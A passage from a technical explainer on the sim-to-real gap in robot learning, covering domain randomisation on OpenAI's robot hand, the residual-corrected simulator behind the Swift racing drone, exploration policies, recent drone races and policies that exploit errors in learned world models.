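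Simulated noise can be the right size but still mislead if it omits correlations between real sensors' errors. The standard practice was to give each simulated sensor independent errors, but Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, presented evidence that some groups of real sensors err together. For example, averaging the readings of eight sensors cuts the error to about a third if their errors are independent and equal in size, but doesn't reduce it if all eight err together. A controller that evolved with independent noise may therefore rely on a precision that the real robot can't provide. Meeden combined independent and shared noise in one model, and the controllers evolved with it transferred better than those from the standard model.

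*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes about unexpected solutions from evolved programs, gathered through requests to the field's mailing lists, and notes that evolution sometimes reveals hidden bugs in code. The collection doesn't show how often this happens, because people submitted the cases that surprised them. Reinforcement learning can reveal such bugs too. Baker and colleagues noticed in 2020 that their simulated agents had learned to exploit the physics engine. This was an interesting finding in a study that never left the simulator, but it would have been a serious problem on a robot.

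### Predicting which gaits will transfer

A simulator that is inaccurate for some behaviours may be quite accurate for others. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, use this in what they call the transferability approach. They had worked with a four-legged robot whose fastest gaits in simulation failed in reality. Their method leaves the simulator unchanged and gives the search an estimate of which behaviours the simulator is accurate for.

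The search starts in simulation, where it can score many gaits quickly. The engineer runs a few of these gaits on the real robot and records how closely each one matches its simulated version. A learning algorithm then uses those trials to fit a transferability function, which predicts how well a gait will transfer from a description of it. The description must use only quantities the simulator can measure for any gait, such as how high the feet lift or how long they slide, so that the search can estimate the transferability of gaits that have never run on the robot.

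From then on, the search maximises both simulated score and predicted transferability. It drops a gait only if another is at least as good on both and better on one. Suppose gait A reaches 30 centimetres per second in simulation but has a predicted transferability of 0.2 out of 1. Gait B reaches 22 centimetres per second with a transferability of 0.9, and gait C reaches 20 with 0.5. The search drops C, because B is better on both, and keeps A and B. An engineer who wants a working robot would pick B, whereas a search for speed alone would have returned A.

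This is better than simply testing the top scorer because each real trial also provides information about similar gaits. If A falls over because its feet slip, the function will predict poor transfer for other gaits with long slides. In the earlier search over 10,000 plans, where about ten triggered a flaw in the simulator, one failed trial could be enough to reject all ten. But this works only if the description includes whatever the ten plans have in common, because otherwise the function can't distinguish them from sound plans.

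The method also can't identify gaits that score poorly in simulation but would be excellent in reality, because the score still comes from the simulator. Finding those gaits would require correcting the simulator itself, for instance with a residual model fitted to real data.

### Training in many simulators at once

In domain randomisation, the engineer trains the policy in many different simulators instead of predicting where one simulator is wrong. A trick that works only at one exact level of friction will then fail in most of them, lowering the policy's average score.

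The engineer lists the parameters that may be wrong, such as masses and friction coefficients, and chooses a probability distribution for each. At the start of every run, the program draws a value for each parameter and holds it fixed until the run ends. The learning algorithm updates the policy after many such runs and repeats the process with new draws. If $\xi$ stands for the drawn parameters, $p$ for their distribution and $\theta$ for the policy's adjustable settings, the objective is

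$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right]$$

Muratore and colleagues' SPOTA, which estimates simulation optimisation bias, has the same objective but trains each candidate on a fixed sample of simulators. Drawing new simulators throughout training gives the policy less opportunity to overfit any one of them. The policy can still overfit the distribution, for example by relying on something that is the same in every simulator.

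A policy that reacts only to its current observation has to compromise between the simulators. Suppose each push should turn a block by 10 degrees, and the motor turns it by either 0.75 or 1.5 degrees per unit of command, with equal probability. If the observation doesn't show which motor is in use, the policy must send the same command to both. The command with the lowest average squared error is 8 units, which turns the block 6 degrees with the weak motor and 12 degrees with the strong one.

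A policy with memory can do better because the motor stays the same throughout a run. It can send 8 units, observe that the block turned 6 degrees, and send 13.3 units next time to get 10 degrees. This amounts to system identification during the task, and no engineer has to program it. Training favours networks that use their early observations because those networks score higher over the whole run.

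By 2018, researchers had used simulations with randomised dynamics to train a robot arm to push an object to a chosen location. The policies trained only in simulation, yet they performed about as well on the real arm as in simulation, even with significant calibration errors. Pushing one object is fairly simple, and a test on a harder task followed later that year.

### A robot hand with a hundred years of practice

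In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2018) trained a policy to turn a block in the palm of a robot hand. They used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers, 24 degrees of freedom and motors that pull on tendons. Whenever the block reached the target orientation, they set a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target without reaching it, or completed 50 rotations.

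They knew their simulator was wrong in some ways. It applied force directly to the joints instead of through tendons, and it treated contacts as rigid although real fingertips deform. They calibrated the model against the real hand but still called it a rough approximation.

They then randomised most of what was left. They multiplied the original masses by 0.5 to 1.5, friction by 0.7 to 1.3, and joint damping by 0.3 to 3, and slightly varied the strength and direction of gravity. They also added crude substitutes for effects the simulator lacked, including delayed and noisy actions, slack in the motors, moments when the tracking system lost track of a marker, and small random pushes on the block.

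They also kept the readings from the hand's fingertip touch sensors out of the policy's inputs, because those readings depend on air pressure and temperature as well as contact and would have been difficult to simulate. The policy instead used the positions of the fingertips and the block, and the rotation the block still needed. A separate network, which predicted future rewards during training, received exact joint angles and speeds from the simulator. This did no harm because the real hand needed only the policy.

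Andrychowicz and colleagues ran 100 trials of each task in simulation and ten on the real hand. They trained all the policies with every randomisation.

| Task | Median rotations in simulation | Median rotations on the real hand |
|---|---:|---:|
| Block, tracked with markers | 50 | 13 |
| Block, tracked with markers, one wrist joint locked | 50 | 28.5 |
| Block, seen through cameras | 33 | 11.5 |
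| Eight-sided prism, tracked with markers | 30 | 5 |

The policies transferred but lost a lot of performance. Because trials stopped at 50 rotations, the table may understate the loss for the block. But counting consecutive successes makes a small difference in reliability look large. If every rotation has the same chance of success, a median of 13 corresponds to about 95% per rotation and a median of 50 or more to at least 98.6%, so a difference of a few percentage points per rotation would account for the whole drop.

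The wrist result also shows that a simulated score can be a poor guide to transfer. The hand most often dropped the block while tilting its wrist down, so the researchers trained another policy with that joint locked. In simulation, the original policy averaged 43.4 rotations and the locked-wrist policy 44.2, but on the real hand they averaged 18.8 and 26.4. Some of that difference could be chance, since each policy had only ten trials and results ranged from 1 to 50. The researchers also observed that the locked-wrist policy handled the block more deliberately.

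To find out which randomisations mattered, the researchers trained four more policies, each without either one group of randomisations or all of them. They tested these and the policy trained with every randomisation on the same hand, mixing the trials in case the hand's condition changed.

| Training simulator | Median rotations on the real hand | Individual trials |
|---|---:|---|
| Everything randomised | 13 | 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4, 1 |
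| No observation noise | 8.5 | 45, 35, 23, 11, 9, 8, 7, 6, 6, 1 |
| No physics randomisation | 2 | 7, 7, 7, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| No substitutes for missing effects | 2 | 16, 7, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| No randomisation at all | 0 | 6, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A policy needed about three years of simulated experience, or one and a half hours of computing, to learn the task in the plain simulator. Reaching the same performance in the fully randomised simulator took about a hundred years of simulated experience, or 50 hours of computing. The policy trained in the plain simulator failed to complete a single rotation in six of its ten real trials, even though training scores alone would have favoured that simulator.

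This is good evidence that the plain policy depended on the details of its simulator, but it doesn't identify a particular exploit. Andrychowicz and colleagues didn't trace the failures to specific errors, though Jakobi and colleagues had done so with the light seeker. Neither varied physics nor the substitutes for missing effects were enough on their own. Each row of the table also comes from only one trained policy, so the table can't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

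Adding observation noise in training made no clear difference when markers tracked the block, probably because the tracking system had very little noise. It mattered more with cameras, whose estimates are less precise. The median was 11.5 rotations when training included the noise and 3.5 when it didn't. This fits the 1995 finding that simulated noise should resemble the noise on the real machine.

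Memory also had a large effect. The policy with memory reached a median of 13 rotations on the real hand, while two versions without it reached 3.5 and 3 and often got stuck until time ran out. The tests were run at different times, so changes in the hand may explain part of the difference. After the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the researchers could predict from its memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases, where guessing would be right about half the time. In the simulator without randomisation, policies with and without memory learned equally fast and equally well, as one would expect if memory is useful mainly for working out which physics applies.

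Some failures came from things that none of the simulators included. The real hand had screw holes that the simulated hand lacked, and the edge of an object sometimes caught in one. The researchers also tried a sphere but never got more than a few rotations in a row. They suggested this was because they hadn't randomised how objects roll, or because a rolling object is more sensitive to small imperfections like the screw holes.

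### Average case or worst case

Domain randomisation maximises average performance, so the resulting controller can fail in rare conditions. Suppose only one motor in a hundred is weak. The best single command on average is about 6.7 units, which turns the block the full 10 degrees with a strong motor but only 5 with a weak one. If falling 5 degrees short is enough to drop the block, the robot will fail whenever it has a weak motor, but these failures will barely lower the average score.

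Robust optimisation protects against this by maximising the result in the worst simulator:

$$\max_\theta \; \min_{\xi} \; J(\theta,\xi)$$

If $J$ falls as the error grows, the best command is 8.9 units. It turns the block 6.7 degrees with the weak motor and 13.3 with the strong one, an error of 3.3 degrees either way. The command is the same however rare weak motors are, so in this example 99 blocks in 100 turn a third too far to reduce the error on the one turned by a weak motor. That may be sensible if a dropped block would injure someone, but wasteful if the hand can pick the block up again.

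Some methods fall in between, such as EPOpt, which focuses on the simulators where the policy does badly. Others train the policy against an adversary that tries to make it fail. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite work by Pinto and colleagues in which this helped policies transfer to physical robots.

Whichever objective the engineer uses, the range of conditions still has to be chosen. The real robot may fall outside a range that is too narrow, as the plain simulator showed in the extreme, while too wide a range makes the policy cope with conditions it will never meet. Adding a motor half as strong as the weak one to the example would raise the smallest possible worst-case error from 3.3 degrees to 6, even if no such motor existed. Similarly, a walking robot might cross a dry floor at the slow pace it would need to stay upright on ice. A policy with memory loses less performance this way if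 a few safe actions reveal the conditions, but memory can't help if the first mistake ends the run.

Measurements can narrow the choice of randomisation ranges. Andrychowicz and colleagues centred many of their ranges on values from calibrating the real robot hand. Data from the real robot can narrow the choice further, as in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* and *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018). Collecting that data gives up part of the appeal of zero-shot transfer, because the engineer has to run an imperfect policy on the robot.

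### Randomisation in 2026

Researchers still use domain randomisation, including for kinds of transfer that the 2018 experiments didn't attempt. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) gives different robot hands a common set of actions, so that a policy can control a hand it has never trained on. The paper also calls this zero-shot transfer, but it tests the move to a new body rather than the move out of the simulator. On the Shadow hand, which OpenAI also used, a policy that hadn't trained on that hand scored 80.1 without domain randomisation and 85.7 with it. Training that included the Shadow hand scored 99.3, so randomisation closed less than a third of the gap.

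Aljalbout and colleagues reported that the rigid bodies and simplified contacts that limited OpenAI's simulator in 2018 are still common. Randomising the friction coefficient doesn't make a rigid fingertip deform, so trying more random values can't close this gap between simulation and reality.

Cameras also cause errors, though training on randomised images can help a good deal. In the OpenAI experiment, the network that located the block trained only on rendered pictures with random lighting, colours and camera positions. Its average error rose from 2.7 degrees and 3.1 millimetres on rendered pictures to 5 degrees and 9.3 millimetres on real ones, but the hand could still turn the block. The game-playing agent in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* had far less success with a camera in 2026.

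## A racing drone whose simulator was corrected with flight data

Domain randomisation leaves a simulator's errors in place and trains the policy to tolerate them. Engineers can also run the real machine for a short time, measure the simulator's errors and correct them. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) did this for Swift, an autonomous drone that won most of its races against each of three human champions.

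### The races

In first-person-view drone racing, pilots steer remotely, wearing headsets that show the view from the drone's camera. Swift's course had seven square gates in a space 30 metres square and 8 metres high. A lap was 75 metres long, and the first drone to complete three laps won. The human pilots flew drones of the same weight, shape and power as Swift's, and had a week to practise on the course. The races took place in June 2022 in an airport hangar near Zurich, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*.

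Swift had to estimate its position and motion from onboard cameras and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. This estimate drifted at high speed, so a neural network located the gates in the camera image, and software compared them with a map of the course to correct the drift. The policy, a much smaller network, used the corrected estimate and the position of the next gate to choose the drone's thrust and rotation.

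The policy was trained in a simulator with PPO, the same algorithm whose policies had failed on Muratore and colleagues' laboratory devices. It was rewarded for approaching the next gate, keeping that gate in view and flying smoothly, and it lost five points for a crash. Training ran 100 simulated drones in parallel and took 50 minutes on one workstation to complete 100 million steps.

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins | Opponent's best time (seconds) |
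|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 | 17.956 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 | 18.746 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 | 21.160 |

Swift's best time was 17.465 seconds. It lost ten races: four after hitting the opponent's drone, four after hitting a gate, and two because it was slower. The policy had no information about the other drone, so it couldn't steer around it. It also flew for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind, while human pilots with a clear lead slow down to avoid a crash. This behavior comes from a badly chosen reward, which was for speed rather than winning.

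Human pilots could also carry on after a crash if the drone still flew, but Swift had never trained to do so. Its gate detector relied on the hangar looking as it had in training. A digest by the Japanese technology agency NEDO gives an overly bright room as an example of conditions Swift couldn't handle.

### Fifty seconds of flight data

The simulator was detailed even before the correction. It modelled the battery's falling voltage, which most robot simulators leave out, and predicted the commands to each motor with less than 1% error. But the real air didn't push on the drone exactly as the equations predicted, and the onboard position estimates were often wrong during fast flight.

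Kaufmann and colleagues first trained a policy on exact simulated positions, then flew it on the real course using positions from a motion-capture system, which tracks a drone with fixed external cameras. Three runs gave about 50 seconds of flight. The onboard sensors recorded throughout, so the researchers knew both the drone's actual position and the position its own software had estimated.

The difference between the two is the perception residual. It varied even when the drone repeated a manoeuvre, so the researchers modelled it with Gaussian processes, which predict a range of likely errors for each situation instead of a single value. They fitted nine, one for each of the three components of position, of velocity and of orientation. In later training, the program drew a sequence of errors from the model and added it to the simulated drone's true state. The errors therefore drifted over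 time, as they do in flight, instead of jumping at every step as independent noise would.

The dynamics residual is the difference between the drone's measured acceleration and the simulator's prediction. It was nearly the same each time, so a single correction was enough:

$$a_{\text{corrected}}(s,c) = a_{\text{sim}}(s,c) + a_{\text{res}}(s,c)$$

Here $s$ is the drone's state, $c$ is the commanded thrust, and $a_{\text{res}}$ comes from the five most similar moments among 800 to 1,000 recorded ones.

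The researchers added both residual models to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps, a fifth of the original training. The policy then flew the drone on the real course using only the drone's onboard sensors.

The researchers also tried a second round, recording the new policy's flights, fitting new residuals and training again. In simulation, the two policies' lap times differed by about 0.02 seconds and their distances from the gate centres by about 9 centimetres, an improvement the researchers judged negligible.

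### Policies without the correction

To see what the correction contributed, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with three alternatives in simulation. One had trained in a simplified simulator and another with domain randomisation. The third, which used no learning, computed the fastest path in advance and tried to follow it. The tests used either simple or realistic aerodynamics, and either exact or realistic position estimates.

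Every method finished the course in the simulator with simple aerodynamics and exact positions. When either the aerodynamics or the position data was realistic, none of the three alternatives to Swift could complete a lap. Swift finished in all four simulators, with slightly slower laps in the realistic ones.

Swift had an advantage in this test because the position errors came from the residual model it had trained on. The researchers acknowledged this and gave the alternatives the same error model. The alternatives then completed more of the course, but only Swift completed it reliably.

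These results show that policies can depend heavily on idealised conditions, but they don't measure how much the correction helped on the real course, because the uncorrected policies never raced there on onboard sensors alone. The first policy completed its three data-collection runs with motion capture, at about 17 seconds each, which suggests that bad position estimates were a bigger obstacle than the simulator's remaining aerodynamic errors.

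The researchers also did not trace the failures to a particular exploit. One possibility is that a policy trained on exact positions learns to pass close to the edges of gates. This saves time in the simulator, but on the real course a small error in the estimated position would cause a crash.

### Fitting parameters or adding a residual

System identification also uses measurements to improve a simulator, but it keeps the simulator's equations and estimates the numbers in them. Kaufmann and colleagues used it before adding any residuals. They modeled drag and other aerodynamic forces as sums of terms that depend on the drone's speed and motor speed, then estimated each term's coefficient from flight data.

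If the equations have the right form, the fitted numbers should also work at speeds the drone hasn't flown, but no choice of numbers will add anything the equations leave out. Similarly, the courier firm could measure exactly how long each traffic light stays red and still have a simulator in which lights never break down.

A residual model can correct an error without explaining it. The firm's vans average 46 minutes on the main road, but the simulator predicts 41, so the firm adds five minutes to the prediction for that route, without needing to know about the breakdowns. The ring road, at 44 minutes, is now faster in the simulator, as it is in reality, so the program returns that route.

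### When the new policy leaves the data

Suppose the simulator also estimates 43 minutes for a river road. That road has traffic lights too, and its real average is 48 minutes, but no van has driven it. Once the firm corrects the main road to 46 minutes, the river road scores best, so the program returns it. Trips now take two minutes longer on average than they did before the correction.

After the firm corrected the error on the route it had tested, a route with an untested error ranked first. If the vans then drive the river road, the firm can correct that route's error too, and the ring road will rank first. But with thousands of routes, this could take many rounds.

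The firm could instead apply the main road's correction to roads it hasn't tried. Adding five minutes to the river road's estimate gives the right answer, but adding five minutes to the ring road's would bring it to 49 minutes and make the main road look fastest again. The firm can extend the correction safely only if it knows that the error comes from traffic lights, and the residual model was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

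Swift's dynamics residual has the same limitation. Suppose the recorded flights reached at most 10 metres per second, and at that speed the real drone slowed by 1 metre per second squared more than the simulator predicted. If the missing drag grows with the square of speed, the error at 20 metres per second is 4 metres per second squared. The correction, taken from the nearest recorded moments, would still be about 1, so a policy that flew faster than the recorded flights would do better in the simulator than in reality. The Gaussian processes are safer because the range of errors they predict widens away from the data, so training on them can favour cautious policies there.

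Kaufmann and colleagues kept the new policy fairly close to their data by starting from the policy that had collected the data, training briefly and staying on the same course. They note that the residuals depend on the drone, its sensors, the course and the surroundings, so a new course would need new flights.

Flying the policy that scores best in simulation also provides no evidence about good policies that the simulator underrates. If the simulator had wrongly put the ring road at 50 minutes, the main road would still look faster after its estimate was corrected to 46. The vans would keep using the main road, and nobody would discover that the ring road takes 44.

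### Exploring with policies from the simulator

In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) suggest using the simulator to find policies that explore well, even if none of them can do the task in reality. They argue that exploring usually takes less precision than completing the task. A robot may need an exact sequence of movements to push an object to its target, but a much rougher movement can touch the object and produce data on how it slides.

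Their theory covers tasks with a fixed number of steps $H$ and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The real environment and the simulator have the same states, actions and rewards, but the simulator may assign up to a share $\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$ of the probability to the wrong next states. Their version of the simulation lemma limits the real loss from using the simulator's best policy:

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{real}}(\hat{\pi}) \le 2H^2\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$$

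An engineer needs real data to get a smaller loss than this, but collecting it with the simulator's best policy can fail. Wagenmaker and colleagues show this with a task like a combination lock. In reality, the best policy chooses action 1 at every step. The simulator is wrong only about what happens at the end of that sequence, so its best policy chooses action 2 instead. To discover the mistake, the learner must choose action 1 many times in a row. If that takes 20 steps with two possible actions at each, random choices will succeed about once in a million runs. Adding occasional random actions to the simulator's best policy doesn't help, because that policy keeps choosing action 2.

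A policy trained in the simulator to reach the end of the sequence will also reach it in reality, because the two environments are identical up to that point. The full algorithm generalises this idea:

1. In the simulator, train a set of policies that together reach as wide a variety of situations as possible at each step.
2. In the real environment, follow one of these policies up to some step and then act at random. Half of the real runs go to this.
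3. Use the data to estimate the future reward of each action, working backwards from the last step, and build a new policy from the estimates.
4. Spend the remaining runs testing the new policy and the simulator's best policy in the real environment, and keep whichever scores higher.

The random actions are necessary because situations that look alike in the simulator may differ in reality. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that a policy can cover every situation that can be told apart in the simulator and still never collect the data needed to find the policy that works best in reality. Under their assumptions, though, the exploration policies get close enough to the important situations for a few random actions to reach them.

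Those assumptions are demanding. Both environments must be "low-rank", meaning that $d$ numbers describing each state and action are enough to determine the transition probabilities. The engineer must know these numbers for the simulator but not for the real environment. Some policy must be able to explore every direction in the space of these numbers in the simulator, and $\lambda$ measures how well the hardest direction can be covered. The method for estimating future reward must be flexible enough for both environments. Finally, with $A$ possible actions, the simulator's error must satisfy

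$$\epsilon_{\text{sim}} \le \frac{\lambda}{64\,d\,H\,A^3}$$

The algorithm can then get within any chosen distance $\epsilon$ of the best real policy, with a number of real runs proportional to $d^2H^{16}/\epsilon^8$, apart from a logarithmic factor. On the combination lock, the simpler methods need a number of runs that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The exponents in the algorithm's bound are still large, so halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the number of runs by 256.

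The accuracy condition also leaves little room to improve on the simulator's best policy. With ten features, ten steps and two actions, $\lambda$ can't exceed 0.1, so the simulator may misplace at most about two millionths of the probability. By the simulation lemma, its best policy would lose at most 0.0004 of a possible 10 points. With at least two features and two actions, the condition always keeps this loss below a thousandth of the maximum return. The theorem therefore proves a benefit only for someone who needs a smaller loss. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open whether the condition is necessary.

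Their experiments are better evidence for the method's practical value because their simulators were much less accurate. The experiments used a simplified version of the algorithm, which trains several policies at once and rewards each for doing the task and for behaving differently from the others. A standard learning algorithm then learns the task from the real data these policies collect.

Two of the experiments used a second, altered simulator in place of reality. In one, a robot had to touch a hanging ball with the tip of a chopstick, and the researchers changed the robot's control frequency and the limits on its movements. The policy that had solved the original task never touched the ball, so it received no reward to learn from. The exploration policies touched it occasionally, which was enough for the robot to learn the task. In the other experiment, a robot arm had to hammer a nail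 in a different place and much harder or easier to drive than any in training. Starting from the simulator's best policy worked to some extent, but the robot learned more slowly and less successfully than with exploration policies.

The last experiment used a real robot arm, which had to push a puck 75 millimetres wide from the centre of a surface to its edge. Policies trained in simulation failed without further training, even with randomised friction. Wagenmaker and colleagues then let the arm continue learning in the real world. It failed to learn the task in all six attempts when it collected data with the simulator's best policy, but succeeded in all six when it used 15 exploration policies.

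That is a large difference, though it comes from one task on one robot. The method also suits pushing a puck better than racing a drone, because a clumsy flight may destroy the drone, while a clumsy push does no harm. The theory covers only errors in dynamics, but Swift also had to handle errors in its position estimates.

### Drone racing in 2025 and 2026

Swift's correction needed motion capture to measure the drone's true position. In April 2025, a competition in Abu Dhabi banned such external aids and limited drones to one forward-facing camera and an inertial sensor. The winning entry, from Delft University of Technology, relied on domain randomisation instead. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes its policy, a small network that controlled the motors directly. The network trained in a simulator that varied every physical parameter, most by 40% or more either way.

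MonoRace won the time trial for autonomous drones and then a knockout tournament against human pilots. Its fastest two laps took 16.56 seconds, and it reached about 100 kilometres per hour. In the heat between the two losing semi-finalists, the faster pilot took 19.14 seconds. The official results list no finishing times for the three human champions in their heats against MonoRace, or for MonoRace in the final.

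Bahnam and colleagues trained several policies, some faster and some safer, and compared each one's real flights with 100 simulated ones. The simulator predicted completion times well but not crashes. In simulation all the policies succeeded about 90% of the time, while the one that won the time trial completed five of its seven real flights. Guido de Croon, one of the researchers, said in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* that training used a fast, simplified physics simulator without vision. It could not reproduce the errors in position estimates that caused some of the real crashes.

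Both of the time-trial winner's crashes happened when a manoeuvre exceeded the range of the accelerometer, which then gave wildly wrong readings. During those manoeuvres, the predictions of the drone's own physics model were more reliable than the sensor's readings. The team changed the drone's software to use the model's predicted acceleration whenever the sensor's reading differed too much from it. With the change, the policy completed all three of its flights, compared with two of four before, though these are small numbers.

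The team also used flight data for a kind of system identification. The camera sat on a flexible mount, so a crash or repair could change its angle and cause errors in the position estimates. After each crash or repair, the team flew a lap with a safe policy. Software then adjusted the assumed camera angles until the gates' predicted positions in the images matched where they actually appeared. In tests on ten simulated flights, where the true angles were known, the average error was below one degree on every axis. The calibration corrected the drone's position estimates but left the training simulator unchanged.

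Like Swift, MonoRace couldn't see other drones. In a race between four autonomous drones, it flew into another team's drone while lapping the field and came third. *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release from the organisers published by ITWeb, reports that the Delft team won the main multi-drone race when the competition returned in January 2026. Another team, TII Racing, set the fastest autonomous lap and met the human champion MinChan Kim in a best-of-nine match. With the match tied at four wins each, TII's drone hit a gate in the deciding race and couldn't recover, so Kim won.

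The defence company Anduril has announced another contest for autonomous drones, with a final planned for November 2026 in Ohio. According to Blasting News' *Anduril lancia l'AI Grand Prix* (2026), all teams will fly the same model of drone, so the result should depend on their software.

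## Planning inside a learned simulator

Engineers wrote most of Swift's simulator as equations and used flight data to correct it. A world model is a simulator learned from data, usually by a neural network, with few or no equations written by hand. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026) lists things that are very hard to simulate by hand, including a bag of gravel, a drinks can that bends as someone pulls the tab, and a T-shirt being folded.

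To train a world model, an engineer records each observation a robot or game character receives, the action it takes and the next observation. A neural network learns to predict the next observation from the earlier observations and actions. It can then simulate a run, called a rollout, by repeatedly predicting the result of an action and treating that prediction as the starting point for the next action. If the network also predicts the reward, a learning algorithm can train a policy inside the world model as it would in any other simulator.

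Each prediction builds on the last, so errors accumulate over a long rollout, which is consistent with the simulation lemma. A world model is also reliable only in situations similar to those in the recordings, and elsewhere it may predict impossible events.

### The Doom agent that put out fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built a learned version of a level from the shooting game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. A policy solves the level if it averages more than 750 over 100 runs. They proceeded as follows:

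1. Record 10,000 runs of a policy that acts at random.
2. Train one network to compress each frame of the game into 64 numbers.
3. Train a second network, which has a memory, to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player dies.
4. Use an evolutionary algorithm to find the policy that survives longest inside the second network's predictions.
5. Test that policy in the actual game.

In early experiments, the algorithm found a policy whose movements kept the monsters from ever firing during some runs. When a fireball did begin to form, the policy's movements made it disappear. This was impossible in the actual game. The world model was only approximate and couldn't even keep the number of monsters right. The policy also received the contents of the second network's memory as an input, which made the model's errors easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player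 access to the game engine's internal memory.

Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the model more random. The second network assigns probabilities to many possible next frames and draws one. It rarely draws an unlikely frame when a setting called the temperature is low, and does so more often as the temperature rises. They trained policies at five temperatures and ran each 100 times in the actual game. The figures after ± show how much the scores varied between runs.

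| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the actual game |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the policies survived almost to the end in the model but did no better in the game than a policy that moved at random. At 0.10, the model could no longer jump from frames without fireballs to frames with them, so the monsters didn't fire, whatever the policy did. Almost any policy would have scored close to 2,100 in the model, so the search couldn't use the scores to distinguish good dodging from bad. The model also failed in a different way, by letting policies put out fireballs with particular movements. The table doesn't show how much each failure contributed.

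More randomness helps with both failures. It lets the monsters fire, and it probably disrupts the movements that put fireballs out, because those movements rely on the model responding predictably. Similarly, the Khepera controller that turned exactly ninety degrees each time could circle its arena only in a simulator without noise.

Too much randomness makes the model harder than the game. Fireballs follow less predictable paths, and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. At 1.30, the policy's average score in the game fell to 753, barely enough to solve the level. But its scores varied much less than at 1.15, and Ha and Schmidhuber describe its strategy as less risky.

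The score in the model was no help in choosing the temperature. It was highest at 0.10, where the policy did worst in the game. Only testing the policies in the actual game showed that 1.15 was best.

### How accurate the model would have to be

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, under fairly general conditions, a world model either ranks all policies exactly as reality does, rates them all as equal, or puts some pair in the wrong order. The result applies when policies can vary continuously, for example by making an action slightly more likely. An engineer therefore can't build a model that misses some differences between policies but orders all the remaining pairs correctly. This remains true if the engineer considers only policies that are close to the best.

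The theorem shows that a wrongly ordered pair exists, but the difference between the two policies may be tiny, and a search may never find them. The paper therefore also asks how far ahead a planner can look before a large reversal becomes possible. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model puts at most a share $\delta$ of the probability on the wrong next states. Reality and the model can't prefer opposite policies by more than $\varepsilon$ points each as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

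$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

If the model misplaces 1% of the probability and the engineer can tolerate a reversal of one point, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the horizon about ten times as long, at 101 steps, would require cutting the model's error by a factor of a hundred, to 0.01%. Few engineers can improve a model that much, so most defences try to limit how a policy uses the model.

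### Several models and a penalty for disagreement

One defence is to train an ensemble, which is a group of models that learn the same task separately. In the version that Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, used, the procedure is:

1. Draw several random samples from the recorded data, allowing the same record to appear more than once.
2. Train a separate network on each sample.
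3. At every step of a rollout, pick one of the networks at random and use its prediction.

The networks make similar predictions where there is plenty of data, but tend to make different mistakes where there is little. A plan that depends on one network's mistake is therefore likely to fail when another network predicts the next step.

Suppose the courier firm replaces its traffic simulator with five neural networks trained on a month of delivery records. All five predict 41 minutes for the main road and 44 for the ring road. Few vans took the river road that month, so the predictions for it vary: 35, 38, 40, 42 and 45 minutes. Their average is 40, which makes the river road look fastest, but it actually takes 48. Averaging the predictions isn't enough here because there are too few records of trips on the river road.

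The firm could also penalise uncertain predictions. A planner that does this replaces the predicted reward $\hat{R}$ with

$$\tilde{R}(s,a) = \hat{R}(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u(s,a)$ measures how much the networks disagree about the result of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the firm takes the gap between each route's average and its slowest prediction, and adds that gap to the average. The river road's estimate rises to 45 minutes, and the route drops to last place.

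But the firm now picks the main road, which averages 46 minutes in reality because of breakdowns. All five networks were trained on a month without breakdowns, so they make the same wrong prediction and the penalty for disagreement is zero. Neither an ensemble nor such a penalty can detect an error that every network shares.

MOReL, a 2020 algorithm, applies a harsher version of the penalty by sending the policy into a state it can never leave whenever a prediction is too uncertain. The policy then learns to avoid unfamiliar situations, which is sensible when nobody can collect more data but may also rule out a good policy.

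A penalty also needs a good measure of uncertainty, because a model can be very wrong even when its measured uncertainty is low. Amigo and colleagues tested a small world model and a large one on recordings of a humanoid robot that neither model had trained on. They had each model make several predictions for the same recording, then divided the spread of those predictions by their error. The ratio was 0.665 for the large model and 0.275 for the small one, which the researchers called "confidently wrong".

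### Short rollouts from real states

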